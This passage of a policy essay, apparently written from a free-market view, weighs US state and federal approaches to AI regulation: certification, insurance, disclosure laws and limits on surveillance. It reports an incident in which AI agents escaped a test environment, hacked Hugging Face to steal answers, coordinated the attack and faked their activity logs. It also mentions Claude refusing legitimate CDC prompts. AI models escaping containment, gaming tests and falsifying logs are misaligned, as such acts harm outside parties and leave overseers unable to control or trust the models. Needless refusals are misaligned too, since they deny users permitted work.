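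Would-be certifiers also have their own interests. The organisation Fathom sponsored California's certification bill, SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his plan. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but a public choice theorist would look closely at any rule that limits who may certify.

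### Regulatory markets and the bills of 2025 and 2026

Ball drew heavily on "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government specifies the results it wants and licenses several private regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. Every company must choose one, though it may switch. Because joining is compulsory, Hadfield and Clark do not need to offer protection from lawsuits. Ball's proposal makes joining voluntary, so it must offer a reward large enough to attract developers.

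SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of Ball's plan with a much wider liability shield. The attorney general would approve certifiers, and certification would defeat any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Chamber of Commerce and a lawyers' group, the Consumer Attorneys of California, opposed it. The bill's author agreed to weaken the shield to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence, but the bill stalled that year. Fathom's co-founder then told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the bill would return with a different form of legal protection.

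Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Verification organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result.

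Other legislatures have borrowed parts of the idea. Virginia ordered a study of private verification in April (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. Illinois went further in July with the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make large frontier developers hire federally licensed certifiers. The draft would also require two audits a year and protect the certifiers from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

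| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who approves the certifiers? | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark, 2023 | Yes | Government | None needed |
| Ball, 2025 | No | A government commission | No lawsuits over misuse by others |
| SB 813, first version, 2025 | No | California's attorney general | A defence to all injury and property claims except for intentional misconduct |
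| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | No | A state agency | A court may take an audit into account |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer hires an auditor that meets the law's conditions | None for passing an audit |
| Great American AI Act, draft, 2026 | Yes, if large | A federal centre | A shield for the certifiers |

Legislators have therefore kept the private inspectors but dropped Ball's bargain, which rewarded developers for agreeing to audits. Developers now get little in return for a voluntary audit, and the law requires audits where it offers no reward at all.

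The market Ball imagines hardly exists yet either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that industry groups told legislators the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". Those groups had a reason to resist audits, but competition cannot discipline certifiers until there are several good ones.

### Compulsory insurance

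Insurance gives private insurers a direct financial interest in preventing accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that frontier developers be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and that they be required to insure against that liability. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would not also sue chipmakers or customers, and insurers could better estimate what they might owe.

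An insurer has a financial reason to judge risk accurately, which a government official usually lacks. If the insurer charges too little, it pays claims out of its own capital, and if it charges too much in a competitive market, it loses business. A developer that makes its models safer should pay a lower premium, so it has a reason to be careful long before any court case. Insurance also guards against overconfident developers, because the insurer estimates the risk itself and doesn't share in the profits from a release.

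Insurers have no records of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout expects them to study how an accident might happen and to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do with specialised engineers. He also expects them to pool their money, because no single insurer could bear the risk. The American nuclear pool has a monopoly on liability cover, and Trout thinks a similar pool would work well for AI. With no competitors to copy its research or take its customers, it could fund safety research and give developers unwelcome advice.

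A follower of Hayek should be less pleased with a monopoly insurer, because prices carry useful information when buyers and sellers can go elsewhere. If developers must buy from a monopoly, it could charge far too much and never find out. Trout suggests regulating the premiums or letting developers insure one another through a mutual company. A mutual fits free-market principles better, because regulated premiums would again depend on an official's judgement, which insurance was supposed to replace.

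Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer business policies that exclude those risks. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer offered it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when companies would not build reactors that could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and limited the industry's liability. Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with a pool funded by the industry.

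Each large nuclear reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the extra cost, up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors, the total available is roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

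The pool gives each company a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout calls the whole arrangement a success, but he doesn't think insurance can fully replace regulation, and the nuclear industry had a powerful federal regulator throughout.

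Some free-market writers count the cap as a subsidy, as Barry Brownstein did for the Cato Institute in 1984. A reactor owner pays to insure against the first $16 billion of damage, but neighbours and taxpayers bear the rest of the risk without being paid for it. Nuclear power therefore looks cheaper than it is, and reactor owners have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, far below the cap. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion in total, many times the cap.

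The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such disasters are. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy for nuclear power at only about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. It could be far larger for AI. If a developer's models had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year. With liability capped at $200 billion, the developer would pay for only $200 million of that.

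Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay and requires the company to buy insurance up to that level, the company will bear more of the cost than it does now. This is right as long as the cap is higher than the company's value. In 2024, Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. But for a company worth $800 billion, a $200 billion cap would protect three-quarters of its value from a lawsuit that could otherwise take all of it. By Trout's reasoning, the cap would now have to be much higher.

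Finding the money would be difficult too. Gabriel Weil thinks private policies usually offer at most about $10 billion in coverage. If they covered that much of a $200 billion fund, five developers sharing the rest would owe $38 billion each after a disaster. The largest technology companies could pay that, but a new competitor could not.

### Whether a legal shield makes developers careless

Safety advocates object that a developer with a certificate and no fear of lawsuits will do only what the certifier demands. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the first version of SB 813 would have stopped the family from suing either the company or the software's developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to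 look for dangers, since knowing about them might be evidence of intentional misconduct.

Ball's plan would not produce that result, because it excludes self-driving cars and leaves developers liable for gross negligence. But a developer's ordinary carelessness about misuse would go unpunished unless the certifier noticed it. Ball can reply that the threat of a lawsuit is already weak, because courts may blame only the criminal. The public would give up the chance to bring these uncertain lawsuits and get a guaranteed audit in return.

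That reply creates a problem for the plan, because the shield is worth more to developers the more it takes from victims. If victims would rarely win in court, developers may not bother to join. The bargain can still benefit both sides to some extent, since lawsuits are expensive and developers will pay to avoid uncertainty. Ball mentions a version in which the shield covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. An $800 billion company would then remain liable for most of the harm it could pay for, although people hurt in smaller incidents would still lose their claims.

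Price-Anderson treats victims better because it guarantees a fund to pay them, even though it limits what the industry owes. A legislature could combine the two ideas by requiring certified developers to carry insurance that pays victims of misuse. Developers would lose some of what they gain from the shield, but they would still avoid unpredictable jury awards.

### Whether certification is licensing under another name

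Libertarians have the opposite worry, that officials would still control developers indirectly, because the government decides who may certify and the certifier decides which developers receive legal protection. Murray Rothbard would not hold employers liable for wrongs they did not order, and he would probably not hold a developer liable for a customer's crime either. On that view, the state would be making developers earn a protection they already have by right.

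Ball's main reply is that certification is voluntary. A developer without a certificate can still release any model it likes and face lawsuits, as it does now. If certification becomes slow or political, developers can leave. A licence is different because a company cannot legally operate without one.

Private certification answers the objection only while it stays voluntary. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the first version of the bill as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation but warned against giving private certifiers coercive power. Its example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that grew out of voluntary associations of stockbrokers and now makes and enforces rules for the whole trade under federal supervision. In 2024 an appeals court blocked the authority from expelling a firm before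 the government had reviewed the decision.

AI certification seems to be moving the same way. Illinois has passed an audit requirement that has not yet taken effect, and the federal draft would require government-licensed certifiers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed California's law as a small step in the right direction, told CIO Dive that she expected more "required or expected audits" to follow.

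A libertarian could support certification that doesn't involve the state. American insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers and shops trusted it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, similarly sells insurance for AI agents along with audits against its own standard. Such schemes give nobody legal immunity, and a company that fails the audit can still do business. But they do nothing to restrain a reckless developer that sees no need for a certificate.

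California's law comes close to this model, but the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) opposed it. The trade group, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits once courts could consider them. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. That change would have kept audits more clearly voluntary while letting a careful developer use a good one in its defence.

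## Disclosure rules as the least intrusive option

A disclosure rule forbids nothing and requires less of a developer than an audit does. Officials need little technical knowledge to apply it, and because developers don't need their approval, officials can't trade approval for favours. Insurers can use a company's disclosed test results to set premiums more accurately, and courts can ask whether the company took the precautions it described.

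Disclosure also helps against fraud, which even a minimal state would punish. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 made a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A developer that calls its model safe after its own tests showed it was unsafe deceives its customers in much the same way.

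The argument from fraud supports a ban on lying more easily than a duty to disclose. Someone who keeps quiet has usually deceived nobody, and a developer has no dealings with most of the people its model might harm. The market will not reliably bring out the information either. Buyers ask about faults that affect them, such as wrong answers or leaked data, but they gain little from learning whether a model could help a stranger make a nerve agent. A duty to disclose dangers to third parties therefore needs a different justification, either that the danger is an externality or that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent.

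### The Ball–Kokotajlo proposal

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, took opposite sides on SB 1047. Shortly after the veto they published a joint plan, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). It makes four proposals, which could take the form of laws or voluntary commitments:

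- **New abilities.** A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new ability in one of its models, judged by its own safety plan. It could keep its methods secret, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Goals.** A company would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- **Safety cases.** A company would explain why its models will behave as intended, or at least why they won't cause a catastrophe. It could black out sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
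- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, starting from the final text of SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo explained why they supported disclosure on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball thought it would be extremely hard to write good rules for the next few years and said, "I'm skeptical of the whole guardrails concept." He wanted developers largely to govern themselves, and expected better information to improve the incentives of companies, employees and legislators. Kokotajlo wanted regulations that "take more decision making power away from the companies". He supported disclosure partly because an informed public could later write stronger and more competent rules.

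Kokotajlo expected safety cases to get longer as models became more capable. For GPT-4, a paragraph saying it was too weak to take over the world would have been enough. For a much more capable system, the company would need many pages of experiments to show that the model was not pretending to share its developer's goals. He thought public questions could push companies to make these cases without an official deciding what was good enough.

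Both men also feared concentrated power. Ball imagined a superintelligence that "the CIA, Jane Street, and Moderna have" but ordinary people do not. Kokotajlo worried that everyone might come to rely on AI systems whose real instructions were known only to a few people at the company. These fears give a libertarian a reason to want disclosure even if he dismisses the risk of extinction.

The proposal on whistleblowers is harder to reconcile with freedom of contract. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the exit papers would have barred him from criticising the company, on pain of losing shares worth millions of dollars. He refused to sign. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the shares. A libertarian could say that an employee who sells his silence should keep his word. But a contract binds only the people who make it, and the neighbours of a dangerous laboratory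 never agreed to have its dangers hidden from them. For a similar reason, courts have long refused to enforce promises to conceal crimes.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each of them to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using them internally.

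The law sets no standard for a company's framework, but the company must follow the framework it publishes. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Roughly every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

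All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
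- a developer loses control of a model and somebody is killed or hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks may report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue.

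SB 53 adopts only part of the Ball–Kokotajlo plan. It requires safety documents and protects some whistleblowers, but companies do not have to publish the goals they give their models or tell the public about new abilities in unreleased models. Secrecy also weakens the free-market case for the law, because customers and insurers cannot use the incident reports or the summaries on internal use, which are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

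### New York's RAISE Act

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's law as close to California's. The main differences are a shorter deadline, compulsory registration and larger fines for repeat offenders, up to $3 million according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
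|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
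| Public access to incident reports | No | No |

New York has also set up more administration for its law. A new state office runs the register, and in November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A public choice theorist would see an office with its own staff as an interest group that will seek a larger role.

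### Who accepted SB 53 and who opposed it

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, which makes SB 53 a test of whether a narrower law can win over free-market critics. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown switch requirement and its penalties tied to the cost of training. Late amendments removed the independent audits due to begin in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

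Some of the critics welcomed SB 53. Ball supported it before he went to work for OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation called it "already a better first step" than SB 1047. The foundation preferred disclosure to technical requirements or approval before release because disclosure left companies free to experiment and gave the state information to improve its rules. It also approved of the law's use of existing national and international standards.

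One of the Reason Foundation's two main worries was that the law would stop covering capable models as developers learned to train them with less computing power. By the foundation's figures, efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in four years, and the law would no longer apply to it. The other worry was that summaries due every three months, even when nothing has changed, would become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks.

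The organised opposition in Sacramento came mostly from business groups. The committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes. Anthropic supported the bill.

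Free-market institutes were divided. R Street published the warning about trade secrets and compliance costs, but SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier object mainly to states making the rules. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, they accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Narrowing SB 53 could not have met that objection, because it would still have been a state law.

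### The first year and the attack on Hugging Face

The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks, in February 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. In Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous instead of admitting a breach. Whoever was right, the episode points to a weakness in the law. If companies choose their own promises and are fined for breaking them, they have an incentive to make few promises and word them vaguely.

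The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much harder test. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED.

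An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under the state's disclosure law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear in July whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deception. But the incident must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be hardest to prove.

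Even a compulsory report would have contained little information. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Such a report would not have shown how hard the test environment was to escape or how quickly OpenAI noticed. The public learned what it knows from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account and investigators whom OpenAI let in on limited terms. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed its security failures.

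OpenAI published its account without a regulator demanding it, which lends some support to voluntary disclosure, but it did so five days after the victim had announced the attack. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that report attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A general duty to report would remove that disadvantage.

At the hearing on 10 August, the assemblywoman who chairs the privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. By September the attorney general had announced an investigation into the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or testing. The law's first year has therefore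 not borne out the fear that disclosure would overwhelm officials with paperwork. Its more obvious failure is that it did not cover the most important incident of the year.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states fairly wide room to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Courts are stricter about other disclosure requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two other California laws. One required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the other required online businesses to assess the risk that children would see harmful material.

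An opponent of SB 53 could use both rulings. An incident's date is a plain fact, but whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a fiercely disputed matter of opinion. A company whose managers think catastrophic risk is science fiction must still publish a document about it. Many libertarians would object to this compelled speech as coercion even if the courts allowed it.

SB 53 is easier to defend than the laws the court blocked. Those laws pressured companies over which lawful speech to carry, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also lets companies decide what their disclosures contain. According to the committee's analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a sceptical company could presumably write that it considers them negligible and give its reasons. The ban on materially false statements is even easier to defend,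 because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A libertarian who rejects all compelled speech could keep the ban on false statements and drop the duty to publish. But a company could then avoid any risk of breaking the ban by saying nothing. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish their models' goals would probably meet more resistance in court than SB 53, because those goals include how a chatbot should discuss politics. It would also do more than the other proposals to expose a company or government secretly using a chatbot to steer opinion.

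### A patchwork of state laws

The Reason Foundation feared that another five or ten states would each write their own definitions and leave developers with "a dozen different playbooks". At the time, New York's bill still used training costs to decide which models to cover, and a Michigan bill didn't use computing power at all. So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. New York has since adopted California's thresholds, and Illinois defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the other two states.

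Differences in disclosure laws also cost companies less than differences in product standards. A company can't easily build one model for California and another for New York, but it can write one safety framework and publish it everywhere. Where deadlines differ, it can meet the shortest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are.

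That deals with the cost but strengthens Thierer and Frazier's complaint, since the strictest state then sets policy for people who cannot vote there. It is unclear whether the Constitution would help them. Courts read the Commerce Clause as limiting how far one state may burden trade in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. Frazier told a House subcommittee in 2025 that muddled rulings had created a "false impression" that the limits on states had loosened.

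Congress could replace the patchwork of state disclosure rules with a national law. Under California's SB 53, the state can let companies follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The draft Great American AI Act would impose disclosure requirements, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. A national law is the obvious compromise for a free-market reader who accepts disclosure but dislikes fifty versions of it. Preempting state rules without replacing them would also end the disclosures they require.

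### Whether anyone checks what companies publish

Safety advocates complain that SB 53 relies on companies to describe themselves honestly. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited". Nathan Labenz, who hosted Ball and Kokotajlo on his podcast, liked their plan but doubted that companies would always follow it in good faith, and also wanted mandatory outside testing.

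Ball argued in 2024 that whistleblowers would check whether companies followed their published plans. Employees could report breaches to the government, so it would not need to send inspectors. This suits libertarians because the state acts only on a specific complaint, but it works only if the people who see a problem feel safe reporting it. Late amendments to SB 53 removed its protection for contractors and limited it to staff who work on critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) criticises these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees still have California's general protection if they report a breach of the law, but much less if they report a grave danger that breaks no rule.

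Extending the protection to every employee and contractor would cost careful companies almost nothing and would need no new agency, but it would not catch a danger that the company's staff had missed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, want the state to build up outside evaluation as well. Free-market readers already accept something similar in finance, where investors rely on audited accounts because they know that managers have reasons to overstate their results. The disagreement is over whether the state should require developers to hire an auditor.

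### Disclosure as the first step to heavier rules

Opponents of regulation often suspect that a mild rule is only the beginning. Kokotajlo said he hoped so, and the text of SB 53 suggests that smaller developers may need "additional legislation" later. Later events have given the suspicion considerable support. In September 2026, less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York's governor raised the possibility of a kill switch the same month, before the RAISE Act had taken effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

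California legislators went further on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research and could cap how fast their models improve. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

The order of events does not prove that disclosure caused any of this. California's legislature passed the much stricter SB 1047 before the state had any disclosure law, and Mowshowitz, who supports both AB 1 and SB 27, attributes the change of mood to what AI systems have done since. Disclosure could also help opponents of further regulation. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* presents it as a way to find out whether more regulation is warranted, and a few years of credible reports with nothing alarming in them would be a strong argument for leaving developers alone.

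The Reason Foundation warned of the opposite danger, that if SB 53 produced only routine filings, its failure might push legislators "toward heavier tools". Something close to that has happened, partly because of the narrow scope that the foundation praised. Amendments that made the law easier for business to accept also meant that the Hugging Face attack was not covered, and advocates of audits and shutdown powers now cite that gap. A free-market group that wants to defeat SB 27 would probably do better to support wider incident reporting than to defend the threshold that excluded the attack.

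## Limits on government use of AI for surveillance and coercion

Disclosure laws, audits and liability put duties on companies. People who see the state as the greater danger may care more about what officials do with AI, and many free-market objections to regulation don't apply to rules that bind officials instead of businesses. For example, a law that stops an agency from reading private messages without a warrant takes nobody's property, and the case for it doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence.

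### The falling cost of watching everyone

In the past, governments didn't have enough people to watch everyone. East Germany came close. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 citizens, and more than 100,000 informants. Even so, its officers could open only some of the mail and listen to some of the calls. Most people elsewhere have had some privacy because watching them wasn't worth an official's time.

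In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI could expand government surveillance even if the law didn't change. Paying someone to follow Ball and his family would once have cost far more than the information was worth. If a government with a few thousand analysts can add millions of AI agents, the cost of following him falls to almost nothing.

A rough calculation shows the size of the change. Suppose that about 270 million American adults each send 40 texts, emails and posts a day, and that a human analyst takes ten seconds to read and judge each message. Working 1,800 hours a year, the analyst can review 648,000 messages and costs perhaps $150,000, including overheads. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written when it launched its small model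 Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Suppose each message is 50 tokens and the model writes a 10-token verdict.

| | Human analysts | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 23 cents | 0.01 cents |
| One person's messages for a year | $3,400 | $1.50 |
| Every American adult's messages for a year | $910 billion | $390 million |

The human version would take about six million analysts, more than twice the federal government's civilian workforce. The AI version would cost about 0.4% of the roughly $100 billion that the United States spends on intelligence each year. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost less than $4 billion, and prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly for years. The comparison leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the messages, and end-to-end encryption would prevent the government from reading many of them.

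It also leaves out mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, it would raise nearly 400 million false alarms a year. An agency that spent an hour checking each one would need about 220,000 analysts. A shortage of staff would therefore still limit a government that wanted to be accurate, but one that only wanted a list of likely critics could skip the checking.

### Gaps in American privacy law

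The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and officials generally need a warrant to tap a phone or search a house. The protection is much weaker for information people have given a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a customer's bank records or the phone numbers he dials, because he has shared them with the bank or the phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed it by requiring a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented on grounds that should appeal to libertarians, suggesting that people may still own data a company holds for them, just as a driver still owns the car after handing the keys to a valet.

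Officials can also avoid needing a warrant by buying data. Ball points out that commercial vendors sell sensitive information about Americans, and that analysing data the government already has does not count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws. In a court brief that the Cato Institute and three other groups joined, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, says the Pentagon acquires people's locations, social media posts and web browsing records from companies. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

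A free-market reader may ask why the government shouldn't buy data that any advertiser can buy. One answer is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest and imprison people. A rule that applies only to government buyers keeps the data from the government without restricting sales to private buyers.

Foreign intelligence creates another gap. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, agencies have collected the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI has been able to search the results for Americans' names. A proposal to require a warrant for those searches failed in the House in April 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212. Until recently, an officer had to have somebody in mind before searching, but agencies could use an AI model to search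 the whole collection for people to investigate.

FIRE gives the example of an official who asks a model to find social media posts that criticise the government and then to identify the anonymous authors from other data. American agencies have abused such powers before. FIRE cites the 1976 Senate inquiry into domestic spying, which found that agencies often used illegal or improper methods. FIRE also cites a judge on the secret surveillance court who had trouble getting full accounts of the programmes he was supposed to oversee.

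### Soldiers who can refuse and software that may not

In a sixteenth-century essay, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only one body and two hands, and rules because other people obey him. Murray Rothbard admired the essay and wrote an introduction to it. People sometimes refuse to obey. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. American military law requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders.

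A ruler who depends on thousands of soldiers and clerks has to worry that some of them will refuse orders, delay them or talk to a journalist. Autonomous weapons, which can find, track and kill a person without human involvement, would remove much of that worry. So would software that drew up arrest lists or froze bank accounts. A small group controlling these systems could do things that once required the cooperation of a large part of the population.

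Human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers and officials have carried out most of history's massacres. Software can also be trained to refuse orders, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests under any circumstances. But somebody has to decide what a model will refuse, and refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem.

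Many AI safety advocates want AI systems to accept human control. This makes it difficult for them to support a system that disobeys a tyrant on its own judgement, because it might also disobey an elected government. A rule that a person must approve each use of lethal force avoids this conflict, because the software still follows orders and a person can still refuse to approve a killing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

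In 2026 these worries led to a court case. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the Northern District of California, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

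In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

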